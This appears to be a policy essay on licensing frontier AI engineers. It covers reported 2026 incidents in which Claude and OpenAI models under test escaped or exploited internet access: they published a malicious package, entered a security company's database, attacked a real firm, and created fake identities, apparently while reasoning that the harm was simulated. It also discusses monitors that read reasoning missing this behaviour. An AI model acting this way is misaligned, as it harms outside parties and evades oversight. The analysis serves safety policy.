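Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each one, the testers stated in their instructions that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it online. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that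 shared its name with the fictional target. In the other two incidents, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems.

Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These were the agents that hacked into Hugging Face. Meta has reported similar escapes (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities.

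### The faulty set-up

A licence would be most useful against the set-up errors. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the connection stayed open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A competent reviewer could have found the error by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test. Responsible charge is meant to prevent such mistakes by making one named person confirm that the environment is isolated.

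Checking the set-up beforehand is also much more efficient than reading the results afterwards. Anthropic found its first three incidents, across six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, and they missed a fourth incident, which took place in January but which Anthropic did not find until August.

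However, a licence for Anthropic's own engineers might not have applied to whoever made the error, because the same outside partner built all four tests. Sharma's proposal leaves open whether testers would need a licence, and its research exemption might apply to work on the internal research model responsible for one of the incidents.

Accepted practice can also turn out to be wrong. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was normal in its hacking tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. But a licensed reviewer who followed accepted practice at the time would have approved the test, and a tribunal applying the same standard would have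 found no fault.

It is harder to see how licensing would have prevented OpenAI's incident. Its models broke out of an environment that engineers had meant to isolate, so a routine check of the connection might have found nothing wrong. A reviewer would have needed to spot a weakness that the models later found.

### The models' conduct

Isolating the tests would have protected the victims, but it would not have removed the models' tendency to attack. The British tests show this most clearly, because they involved no accidental connection. An engineering exam cannot yet cover how to correct that tendency, because nobody knows the right answers.

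Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed within weeks, so a licensing exam written in August could have marked the later, better explanation wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. Its researchers then edited the evidence in the transcript and re-ran Mythos 5 from different points. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

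The internal research model at first seemed more reassuring. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped its attack once it discovered that the internet was real. But when the researchers re-ran the model, it usually kept attacking, so the original run had made it look safer than it was.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in how it had trained the models. Its pre-release tests had not revealed the problem because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs of whether the environment was real. It has since added such a test. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings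 were simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

The investigation did produce some lessons that a course could teach now. None of the instructions in the four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block a dangerous action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

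Engineers could learn to state the limits of a test, check that it is isolated and monitor it as it runs. These are simple rules, like those that officials taught midwives a century ago, and they might prevent some harm even if nobody understands why the models behave as they do. The rules would not make the models trustworthy outside the test.

### How much researchers know

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model and are the people most likely to explain its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms in its models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. It has tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google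 DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models by December 2025 (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

This change of direction does not mean the research has failed. Investigators used interpretability to study the 2026 incidents, although the results were only weak evidence about what the models had registered internally. But a licensing exam needs methods that most experts trust, and two leading teams have recently changed their minds about their field's goals.

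Some existing skills are also losing value. Engineers have often checked models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. An engineer who qualified in this technique a year ago might now trust it too much.

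Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, hiring better-qualified engineers would not solve the problem, because they would also lack a reliable method.

Requiring an engineer's sign-off could act on this kind of ignorance only by stopping the work, and its effect would depend on what the engineer had to certify. If engineers had to certify that a model was safe, an honest one could not sign, and the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. If they had to certify only that the team had run a list of tests, almost anyone could sign, and the model might still have a fault that the tests didn't cover. It would be better for engineers to report what the tests had found and what remained uncertain, but somebody would still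 have to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable, which is not purely an engineering decision.

### Decisions about schedule and release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many people at the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. The article draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who may not be typical. Still, their account suggests that many engineers already see the danger, so a licence that taught them about it would add little.

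A licence might help engineers act on what they know. Under Sharma's proposal, the person responsible for final approval could refuse to give it, though the refusal game shows how easily this fails if the company can find a replacement. Widespread doubt among staff could make replacements harder to find, especially senior ones. Fortune quotes Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But people who disagree about whether the problem is fixable would probably also disagree about whether a particular model was fit for release, and a licensing board could hardly punish an engineer for taking the more optimistic view in good faith.

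Executives base their decisions on more than engineering evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic maintained that month that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early September OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra widely but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to reassure investors as well as governments.

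These decisions show that a company can slow down without a licensing law. They also show how many considerations an engineer would have to override by refusing to sign. An engineer can report that a model is good at hacking, but has no special expertise in weighing that danger against lost revenue or a competitor's progress. If legislators licensed only engineers, the licensing board would have no authority over the executives who weigh these considerations.

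A company's refusal can also fail if a competitor takes the work, much as an engineer's refusal fails if someone else is willing to do it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. If engineers at both companies had belonged to one profession with a clear rule against the disputed uses, neither company could easily have provided models for them. But a profession would struggle to agree on such a rule, since how an army should use AI is mostly a political question.

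A sign-off rule that applied only at release would miss much of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased system, "Model 2", heavily for coding and other internal work, and had no plans to release it. The article also reports that employees at both companies have debated keeping all future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An engineer would therefore have to approve a model before internal use, and perhaps before training, when there is least evidence to judge by.

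### When AI agents do the engineering

Licensing assumes that a person does the work, but AI agents now do a growing share of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how the company's researchers use them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed by agents alone in March | In October |
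|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents' success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. An engineer who supervises agents needs to know where they are weak, and a course could teach this, though it would need frequent updating.

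At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure is only a rough guide because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

When an AI agent does the engineering work, the engineer who needs a licence could be the researcher who instructs the agent, the colleague who reviews the result, or the manager who approves its use. The agent has no licence to lose, so the law would have to make a person answer for what it did. Testing the agent before allowing it to do certain work would be a form of product approval rather than occupational licensing.

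There is usually still someone who could be put in responsible charge. An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), stated in September that people set the company's research priorities and decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed and repaired a fault in a software pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Responsible charge suits this arrangement quite well, because a licensed civil engineer also approves work that other people have done.

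The difficulty is the amount of work to review. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Some of that activity needs no review, since an agent may spend hours monitoring a training run. But someone with ten minutes to check an hour's coding may do little more than sign off on it.

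Errors can get past a company's checks even when it expects close scrutiny. On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. Nobody outside the company can check the code for its next model the way readers can check a published mathematical paper.

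Agents are also starting to contribute ideas. In interviews with the company, OpenAI researchers still complained about agents' poor research judgement, but they credited Codex, its coding agent, with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. An exam in designing and writing a training program would then test skills that engineers used less and less. A practical exam in finding hidden faults in an agent's work would be more useful.

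A licence that applied only to people could encourage companies to use more agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. If licensed engineers became scarce or expensive, companies would have another reason to replace them with agents, and each remaining engineer would have more work to check. Legislators could limit how much agent work one person may approve, but they would need a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee its agents' actions, and these might provide such a measure.

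Agents also make standards go out of date sooner. The best outside evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. A disciplinary board would need a legal right to see such evidence, and would have trouble publicly explaining decisions based on it.

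### Misuse by outsiders

A licence for engineers places no duty on the people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The people behind these operations were users of Claude, so an engineer's licence would not have applied to them.

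Engineers build the safeguards that malicious users try to get round, so training and sign-off could help indirectly. A reviewer might insist that a team test whether users can trick a model into helping with an attack, and that someone monitor for suspicious accounts after release. Anthropic already does much of this without a licensing law, so licensing would add most at a developer that neglected it.

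Companies again decide partly on commercial grounds how strict the safeguards should be. Anthropic updated its models in September partly in response to complaints that they refused too many legitimate requests, according to Axios. Stricter safeguards stop more criminals but also annoy more customers. An engineer can measure both effects, but a professional standard would have to set the balance between them. Restricting dangerous abilities to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra, acts on the problem more directly because it controls who gets access.

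### The case for licensing a young field

Supporters of licensing have a good reply to the objection that AI safety is too immature for it. Other fields began licensing before they understood everything, including medicine, which licensed doctors when much of its knowledge was poor. A profession can also help produce the missing knowledge by making its members report failures and sharing the lessons with every licence holder.

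The 2026 incidents give this argument some support, because several organisations had similar failures within a few months. If a professional body had collected near misses and warned its members that models under test might attack outsiders, some of the later tests might have been safer. The lesson about mixed signals and impossible tasks was new to Anthropic in the summer, but any competent tester can now learn it, so it now falls under the first cause of harm rather than the second. A profession that required its members to keep up to date could speed this process.

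But the history gives less reason to expect licensing to prevent harms that nobody understands. The midwifery laws enforced precautions that doctors already understood, and early medical licensing may have spread new knowledge without doing much to create it. Developers can also share lessons without a licence. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, and agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

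A stronger argument for licensing is that the victims may not be customers. Unlike a hairdresser's customers, the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had not hired anyone and had no reviews to read, so studies of customer ratings are very weak evidence about whether a licence would have protected it. This justifies having someone outside the AI company set safety requirements, though those requirements could apply to the company instead of its engineers.

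A licence also doesn't have to act on every cause to be useful. Anthropic's incidents needed both a faulty set-up and a badly behaved model, so preventing either would have prevented the incidents. Suppose testers mistakenly leave one environment in 100 connected to the internet, and a connected model does harm in 21 per cent of runs, about the rate of unauthorised actions in the British tests. That makes 2.1 harmful runs per 1,000. A licence that halved the set-up mistakes would halve the harm, even if nobody learned anything new about the model.

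The benefit shrinks if models can escape even when nobody makes a mistake, as OpenAI's did. If a model also broke out of one in 200 properly isolated environments, there would be about 7 harmful runs per 1,000, and halving the set-up mistakes would reduce that only to about 6. These mistake and escape rates are invented, but the comparison suggests that better engineering practice will prevent a smaller share of the harm as models get better at escaping, unless containment also improves.

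## What a licence would cost

The fifth premise is that a licence's benefits would exceed its cost and that cheaper measures would not do as well. Otherwise, a licence would not be worthwhile even if it prevented some accidents. For American occupations that only some states license, the best estimate is that the average licence does more harm than good. But that estimate leaves out harm to third parties, and preventing such harm is the main reason to license AI engineers. The direct cost at frontier AI developers could range from about $10 million to $19 billion, depending mostly on how many people need the licence and how long it takes to get.

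### The loss to workers and customers

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) treats a licence as compulsory training that delays a worker's career but may improve the work. It measures the licence's effect on "occupational surplus", which is how much better off workers and customers are, in total, than if the occupation were banned.

The study used a government survey of about 625,000 American workers between 2015 and 2018 to calculate the share of workers with a licence in each occupation and state. It then compared the same occupation across states, allowing for general differences between them. For example, dispensing opticians, who supply prescription glasses, need a licence in 21 states but not in the other 29. Licensing everyone in an occupation raised hourly wages by about 15 per cent and weekly hours by 3 per cent, but cut employment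 by about 29 per cent. It also delayed people's entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years.

The survey had no questions about whether workers were better off or whether the quality of their work had improved, so Kleiner and Soltas inferred both from people's choices. If higher wages fully made up for the training, the occupation would attract as many people as before. A fall in employment therefore suggests that the licence made workers worse off. Kleiner and Soltas judged quality by customers' total spending, which will rise if the work has improved by more than its price has risen, and fall if it hasn't.

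The main welfare estimate corresponds to a slightly smaller fall in employment, of about 24 per cent. It assumes that employment changes by 3 per cent when pay, after the cost of training, changes by 1 per cent, so workers lost about as much as they would from an 8 per cent pay cut. Total spending on the work fell by about 6 per cent, because wages and hours rose by less than employment fell. The model assumes that customers spend 2 per cent less when the price, adjusted for quality, rises by 1 per cent, so this adjusted price must have risen by about 3 per cent. After an allowance for changes in working hours, customers' loss comes to about 3.5 per cent.

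Workers and customers lost about 12 per cent of the occupational surplus, with roughly 70 per cent of the loss falling on workers and 30 per cent on customers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total loss runs from about 1 to 22 per cent, and the customers' loss alone could easily be zero. Other reasonable assumptions about how strongly people respond to pay and prices give total losses of 8 to 22 per cent.

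The estimate depends heavily on how far employment fell. The fall was between 18 and 32 per cent in most of the researchers' checks, but it was 8 per cent and not statistically significant when they compared only similar occupations within the same state. If the fall was 8 per cent, customers would have gained slightly more than workers lost, by the arithmetic above. The 12 per cent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that many of these licences cost more than they are worth, but not a precise measure of the loss.

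### Why the estimate may not apply to AI

Licensing looked better in occupations that more states license. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that a licence adds nothing to what customers will pay in an occupation that no state licenses, but about 50 per cent in one that every state licenses. An effect that large would make licensing beneficial. Their main estimate excludes occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, so the 12 per cent loss does not apply to doctors.

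AI engineering is at the unlicensed end of this range, which suggests a loss of more than 12 per cent. But the pattern is a weak guide here, because states may have licensed the occupations where licensing helps most, and they have had little time to consider AI engineering.

A more serious problem is that the model counts only benefits that customers will pay for. To turn the average loss into a gain, the benefit to third parties would have to equal about 9 per cent of the price of the work for each year of required training. Kleiner and Soltas find this implausible for occupations that only some states license, such as opticians, although they know of no study that measures the benefit. A benefit of that size is much more plausible for people who build frontier models, since one accident could harm millions of strangers. The estimate therefore does not rule out a licence for AI engineers,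 but nearly all of the benefit would have to come from preventing harm to third parties.

### Moving between states, jobs and countries

The model also leaves out the effect of licences on workers' ability to move. Estimates of how much licences discourage Americans from changing state have shrunk. Johnson and Kleiner (2017), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, put the reduction at 36 per cent for occupations with state-specific exams. A year later, their slides, *Licensing & Migration* (2018), gave only 7 per cent for those occupations and 2 per cent for ones with something close to a national exam. The published version (2020) concludes that licensing explains only a small part of the long decline in moves between states. A single national licence for AI engineers would probably do little to discourage such moves.

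Barriers between occupations matter more for AI, because people enter the field from many backgrounds. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that licensing reduces the chance that a worker enters an occupation by 24 per cent, mainly through fees and minimum education and age requirements. It found no significant effect on leaving. Kleiner and Xu's *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* (2020), however, found that licensed workers were 24 per cent less likely to change occupation. The 2025 version adds that licensing discourages people who already have another job more than people without one.

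Kleiner and Soltas similarly found that licensing cut employment by 51 per cent among the quarter of workers from the groups that change occupation most often, but had no measurable effect among the half from the groups that change least. A physicist who might try AI safety research for two years would have much less reason to spend a year qualifying than someone who planned to stay for thirty. A short exam open to everyone would therefore deter fewer useful people than the recognised degree Sharma proposes.

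Immigrants would probably find a licence harder to get. *Occupational Licensing and Immigrants* (Cassidy and Dacass, 2019) found that immigrants to the United States were 30 to 35 per cent less likely to hold a licence than similar people born there. The gap was widest among people with more than a bachelor's degree, and narrower for immigrants who had lived in the country longer or spoke better English. Part of the gap may exist because immigrants choose work that doesn't need a licence, including work in technology. If so, licensing AI engineers would remove one of those options.

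The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 only about 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. Most of the others already publish in English, so an exam in English would be a minor obstacle for them, but a requirement for an American degree or several years of American experience would be a much larger one.

### Inequality

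A licence might also raise the pay of people who are already rich. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 licensed American occupations with the rest of the workforce from 1983 to 2019. The pay gap between workers in licensed occupations and similar workers elsewhere grew slightly overall. It widened significantly in high-paying occupations but not in middle- or low-paying ones, so earnings among licensed workers became more unequal.

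The researchers attribute the change to growing demand for skilled work while licensing limited the number of people who could do it. Doctors' and dentists' pay might have risen anyway, so the study does not prove that licensing was the cause. But the explanation fits AI engineers well, because demand for them is growing fast and few people have experience training frontier models.

A licence can help some people whom employers would otherwise overlook. Bae and colleagues cite research in which Black men gained more from a licence than white men, apparently because it showed employers that the holder had no criminal record. An AI licence could similarly help a talented programmer without a famous university on their CV, but a voluntary certificate could do this too.

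### The direct cost at frontier developers

The largest direct cost of an AI licence would be the working time that highly paid people lost to studying and waiting. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). Each employee cost an average of about $107,000 a month (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). The 110 staff at OpenAI's British arm cost even more in 2025, an average of about £2.3 million each, including share awards (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026).

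These averages include staff who aren't engineers, and the value of shares may reflect investors' hopes more than the work an employee does in a month. The table therefore also uses a lower value of $40,000 a month. The numbers of people and months are assumptions for all frontier developers combined.

| Who needs a licence | People | Working months lost by each | Cost at $40,000 a month | Cost at $107,000 a month |
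|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only people who approve training runs, dangerous tests and releases | 500 | 0.5 | $10 million | $27 million |
| Most engineers who train or test models | 5,000 | 3 | $600 million | $1.6 billion |
| All technical staff, with a long course and a wait for the exam | 15,000 | 12 | $7.2 billion | $19 billion |

The highest estimate is almost 2,000 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the design of the licence rather than from uncertainty about pay. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the average licence in their study takes about 1.4 years of a worker's time, so twelve months is not an extreme assumption. At Anthropic's average pay, 1.4 years would be worth about $1.7 million per person.

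Waiting for the exam can cost as much as studying for it. If the board held an exam twice a year, someone who became ready at a random time would wait three months on average. Letting candidates work under supervision in the meantime would avoid most of this loss. The table leaves out exam fees, the board's budget and the value of the work lost when people fail or decide not to apply.

The figures in the table are one-off costs of qualifying the whole workforce. If a fifth of the staff were new each year, the yearly cost after that would be about a fifth as much. At the higher pay, the middle version would then cost about $320 million a year, so to break even it would have to prevent a $1 billion accident roughly every three years. The cheapest version would have to prevent one about every 185 years, and the most expensive nearly four a year.

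Supporters could reply that these accidents are too small, because the danger that worries them is a catastrophe. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the most expensive version of the licence would pay for itself by reducing the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points. This is a good reason not to reject a licence just because it costs billions. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and the same calculation would justify almost any safety measure that might work, so it can't show that a licence is the best one.

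### Costs that are harder to measure

An exam also lags behind practice. Suppose the syllabus is a year old when candidates sit the exam, and licences last five years before renewal. The average licence holder would have qualified two and a half years ago, using material that is now three and a half years old. In December 2026, that material would date from mid-2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. Engineers would keep learning at work, but a company might still prefer the methods in the syllabus to better ones, because the syllabus methods would be easier to defend before a disciplinary tribunal.

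Existing companies would strongly influence the rules even if their employees did not run the board. Few people elsewhere know how to train a frontier model, so the board would need these companies' advice, and they would naturally recommend the methods they use. If candidates also needed supervised experience with such a model, a handful of companies would decide who could enter the profession. A new company might then have to hire its first licensed engineers from its competitors.

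University researchers and open-source programmers usually have no employer who would pay them a frontier developer's salary while they qualified for a licence. Sharma would exempt both groups, but Turner and Goodman's wider definition could include a university researcher whose job is to build AI systems. Outside researchers often find faults that developers have missed, so a rule that kept them from training or testing models could make AI less safe. But an exemption would give companies a reason to describe their work as research or publish part of it as open source.

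Companies could also move the licensed work abroad. OpenAI already employs people in Britain, so it could transfer some tasks there without opening a new office. A government could respond by requiring licensed engineers for any model sold in its territory, wherever the company built it. It would then have to check work done in other countries, and the rule would still not cover models that a company used only internally.

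### Free speech

American licensing laws can also conflict with freedom of speech. In 2013 a traffic camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught Mats Järlström's wife driving through a red light. Järlström, who had trained in electronics in Sweden, calculated that the usual formula for the length of a yellow light gave too little time to drivers who slow down to turn. He sent his findings to officials and journalists, and wrote to the state's engineering board. The board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence.

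Järlström sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, and the board admitted it had violated his rights. In December 2018 a federal judge struck down Oregon's restrictions on the title "engineer" and ruled that he could keep studying and discussing traffic lights, as long as he did not do it for an employer or client. A professional body for traffic engineers later changed its recommended method to allow for turning drivers, so the board had tried to silence someone with a useful point.

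An AI board might act the same way against an unlicensed critic who published a fault in a company's model. The Oregon ruling suggests that a court would protect the critic but would still let a state require a licence for paid work for an employer, which nearly everyone at a frontier developer does. A law that required a licence to publish code would be harder to defend, because a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the US constitution protects computer source code. It is less clear how far that protection extends to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

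### Licensing as a way to slow development

People who want AI development to slow down might regard a shortage of engineers as a benefit. For them, a licence would have the advantage of affecting every developer in the country, since developers are reluctant to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing for its share sale that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but wants any further measures to pace development to apply across the industry.

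However, a licence would probably do little to slow AI development. As Bae and colleagues note, grandfather clauses prevent a sudden fall in the number of practitioners. The shortage would develop over several years, and the most dangerous models might already exist by then. If the law instead made existing staff stop work until they qualified, the delay would start immediately but end when they passed.

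The shortage might also have little effect on the pace of development. Suppose a developer lost a tenth of its engineers and this slowed its progress by only 5 per cent, because progress also depends on computing power and AI agents. A model due in a year would arrive about 19 days late. For comparison, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's safeguards against the theft of its models delayed frontier training by more than a month.

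Licensing could reduce safety work more than work on capabilities. A company might have 1,000 engineers who make its models more capable and 100 who study their safety. If licensing cut the total from 1,100 to 990 and the company kept 950 people on capabilities to protect its release schedule, only 40 would remain for safety. Work on capabilities would fall by 5 per cent and safety research by 60 per cent. A compulsory sign-off rule would force the company to keep some safety reviewers, but it might fill those posts by moving people out of research.

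The company could also give more of the work to AI agents. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A shortage of engineers could therefore barely slow development while leaving fewer people to check the work, which is the opposite of what supporters of a slowdown want.

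Legislators could slow development further by requiring a fixed number of licensed engineers for every large training run and limiting the number of licences. This would cap the number of large runs developers could start, however many AI agents they had. But limiting the runs directly would have the same effect without restricting how many safety researchers companies could hire.

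## Narrower measures compared

A general licence would make every engineer pass an exam, accept a personal duty and risk losing their career. Governments can use each of these mechanisms separately and apply it to far fewer people. The fifth premise fails if these narrower measures would prevent as much harm at lower cost. Several look cheaper, and some cover executives, whom a licence for engineers would leave out. But the evidence for them is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from AI.

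### Voluntary certificates

The mildest alternative is a voluntary certificate for engineers. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains that certificates are most useful for qualities that outsiders cannot see. A customer can judge whether a chatbot writes well, but not how thoroughly the company tested it. A certificate would at least show that the testers had learned how to isolate a dangerous test.

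Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can fail. People may obtain it without meeting the standard, or the standard may be wrong, so that people who meet it are no safer, as seems to have happened with the harder teaching exam in Texas. To prevent the first problem, they recommend repeated checks by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. The second is harder to prevent in a young field, and they suggest concentrating on knowledge that will last, for example through ethics training for developers. The experiment with the ACM's code of ethics gives little reason to expect much from ethics training, and a course in computer security or test design seems a better choice.

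Most of the evidence that certificates change behaviour comes from studies of companies. Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more willing to apply for certification.

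Employers may ignore a certificate because they learn more from their own interviews and tests. Voluntary schemes work best when customers demand them, and few customers ask who tested a model. Demand was also low for the American software engineering exam, which 81 people took. A government could create demand by requiring certified staff on its own contracts, as BCS proposes for the British public sector.

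AI certificates for individuals already exist, but the examples that Cihon and colleagues give are a Finnish course for ordinary citizens and a university programme for executives, neither designed for people who train frontier models. A suitable two-week course for 5,000 engineers would cost about $100 million to $270 million in working time, based on the pay figures used for the general licence. The course would keep nobody out of the field, so it would not cause a shortage of engineers.

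### A named executive

Britain holds individual executives responsible for what happens in banks. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 after a series of banking scandals, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime started, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them.

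The regime also covers less senior staff who could do serious harm. The bank must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs, though regulators do not have to approve them. When they apply to another financial firm, the bank must give a reference covering the past six years. A duty to give such references might have stopped the Texas hospitals from quietly passing on a dangerous surgeon.

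In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built and run by a supplier. The platform failed at once and locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. Anthropic's faulty tests also came from an outside partner. A licence for Anthropic's own engineers might not have covered that partner, but a named executive in charge of dangerous testing would have been responsible for checking its work.

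Whether the regime has made banks safer is much less clear. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two bodies that run the regime, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator, and there was no comparison group. Regulators have fined very few senior managers, which could mean either that the threat of a fine deters misconduct or that it is empty. Firms also complain about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve the burden. One would remove the yearly certification of staff from the legislation.

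For frontier AI, a similar rule would cover very few people. If ten executives at each of six companies spent a month a year on it, and each cost ten times as much as Anthropic's average employee, the total would be about $64 million a year, a fifth as much as the middle version of the general licence.

### What hospital chiefs can change

There is better evidence that the choice of executive matters. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) studies a reform in Chile, where officials had chosen public hospitals' chief executives at their own discretion. The reform introduced open competition and higher pay. Hospitals adopted it at different times, so the paper could compare each hospital that adopted it with others that had not yet done so.

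The death rate in hospitals fell by about 8 per cent over the three years after they adopted the reform, from an average of 2.6 per cent. This is about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths did not rise at neighbouring hospitals or at home, which suggests that hospitals were not simply turning away the sickest people. The kinds of patients admitted did not explain the fall, and death rates had not been following a different trend before the reform.

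These hospitals belonged to the public system that Atal and colleagues studied. Excluding a tenth of doctors there would lower the death rate by only 1.2 per cent and leave hospitals treating fewer patients. Changing how each hospital chose one person apparently lowered the death rate several times as much, without reducing the number of patients treated.

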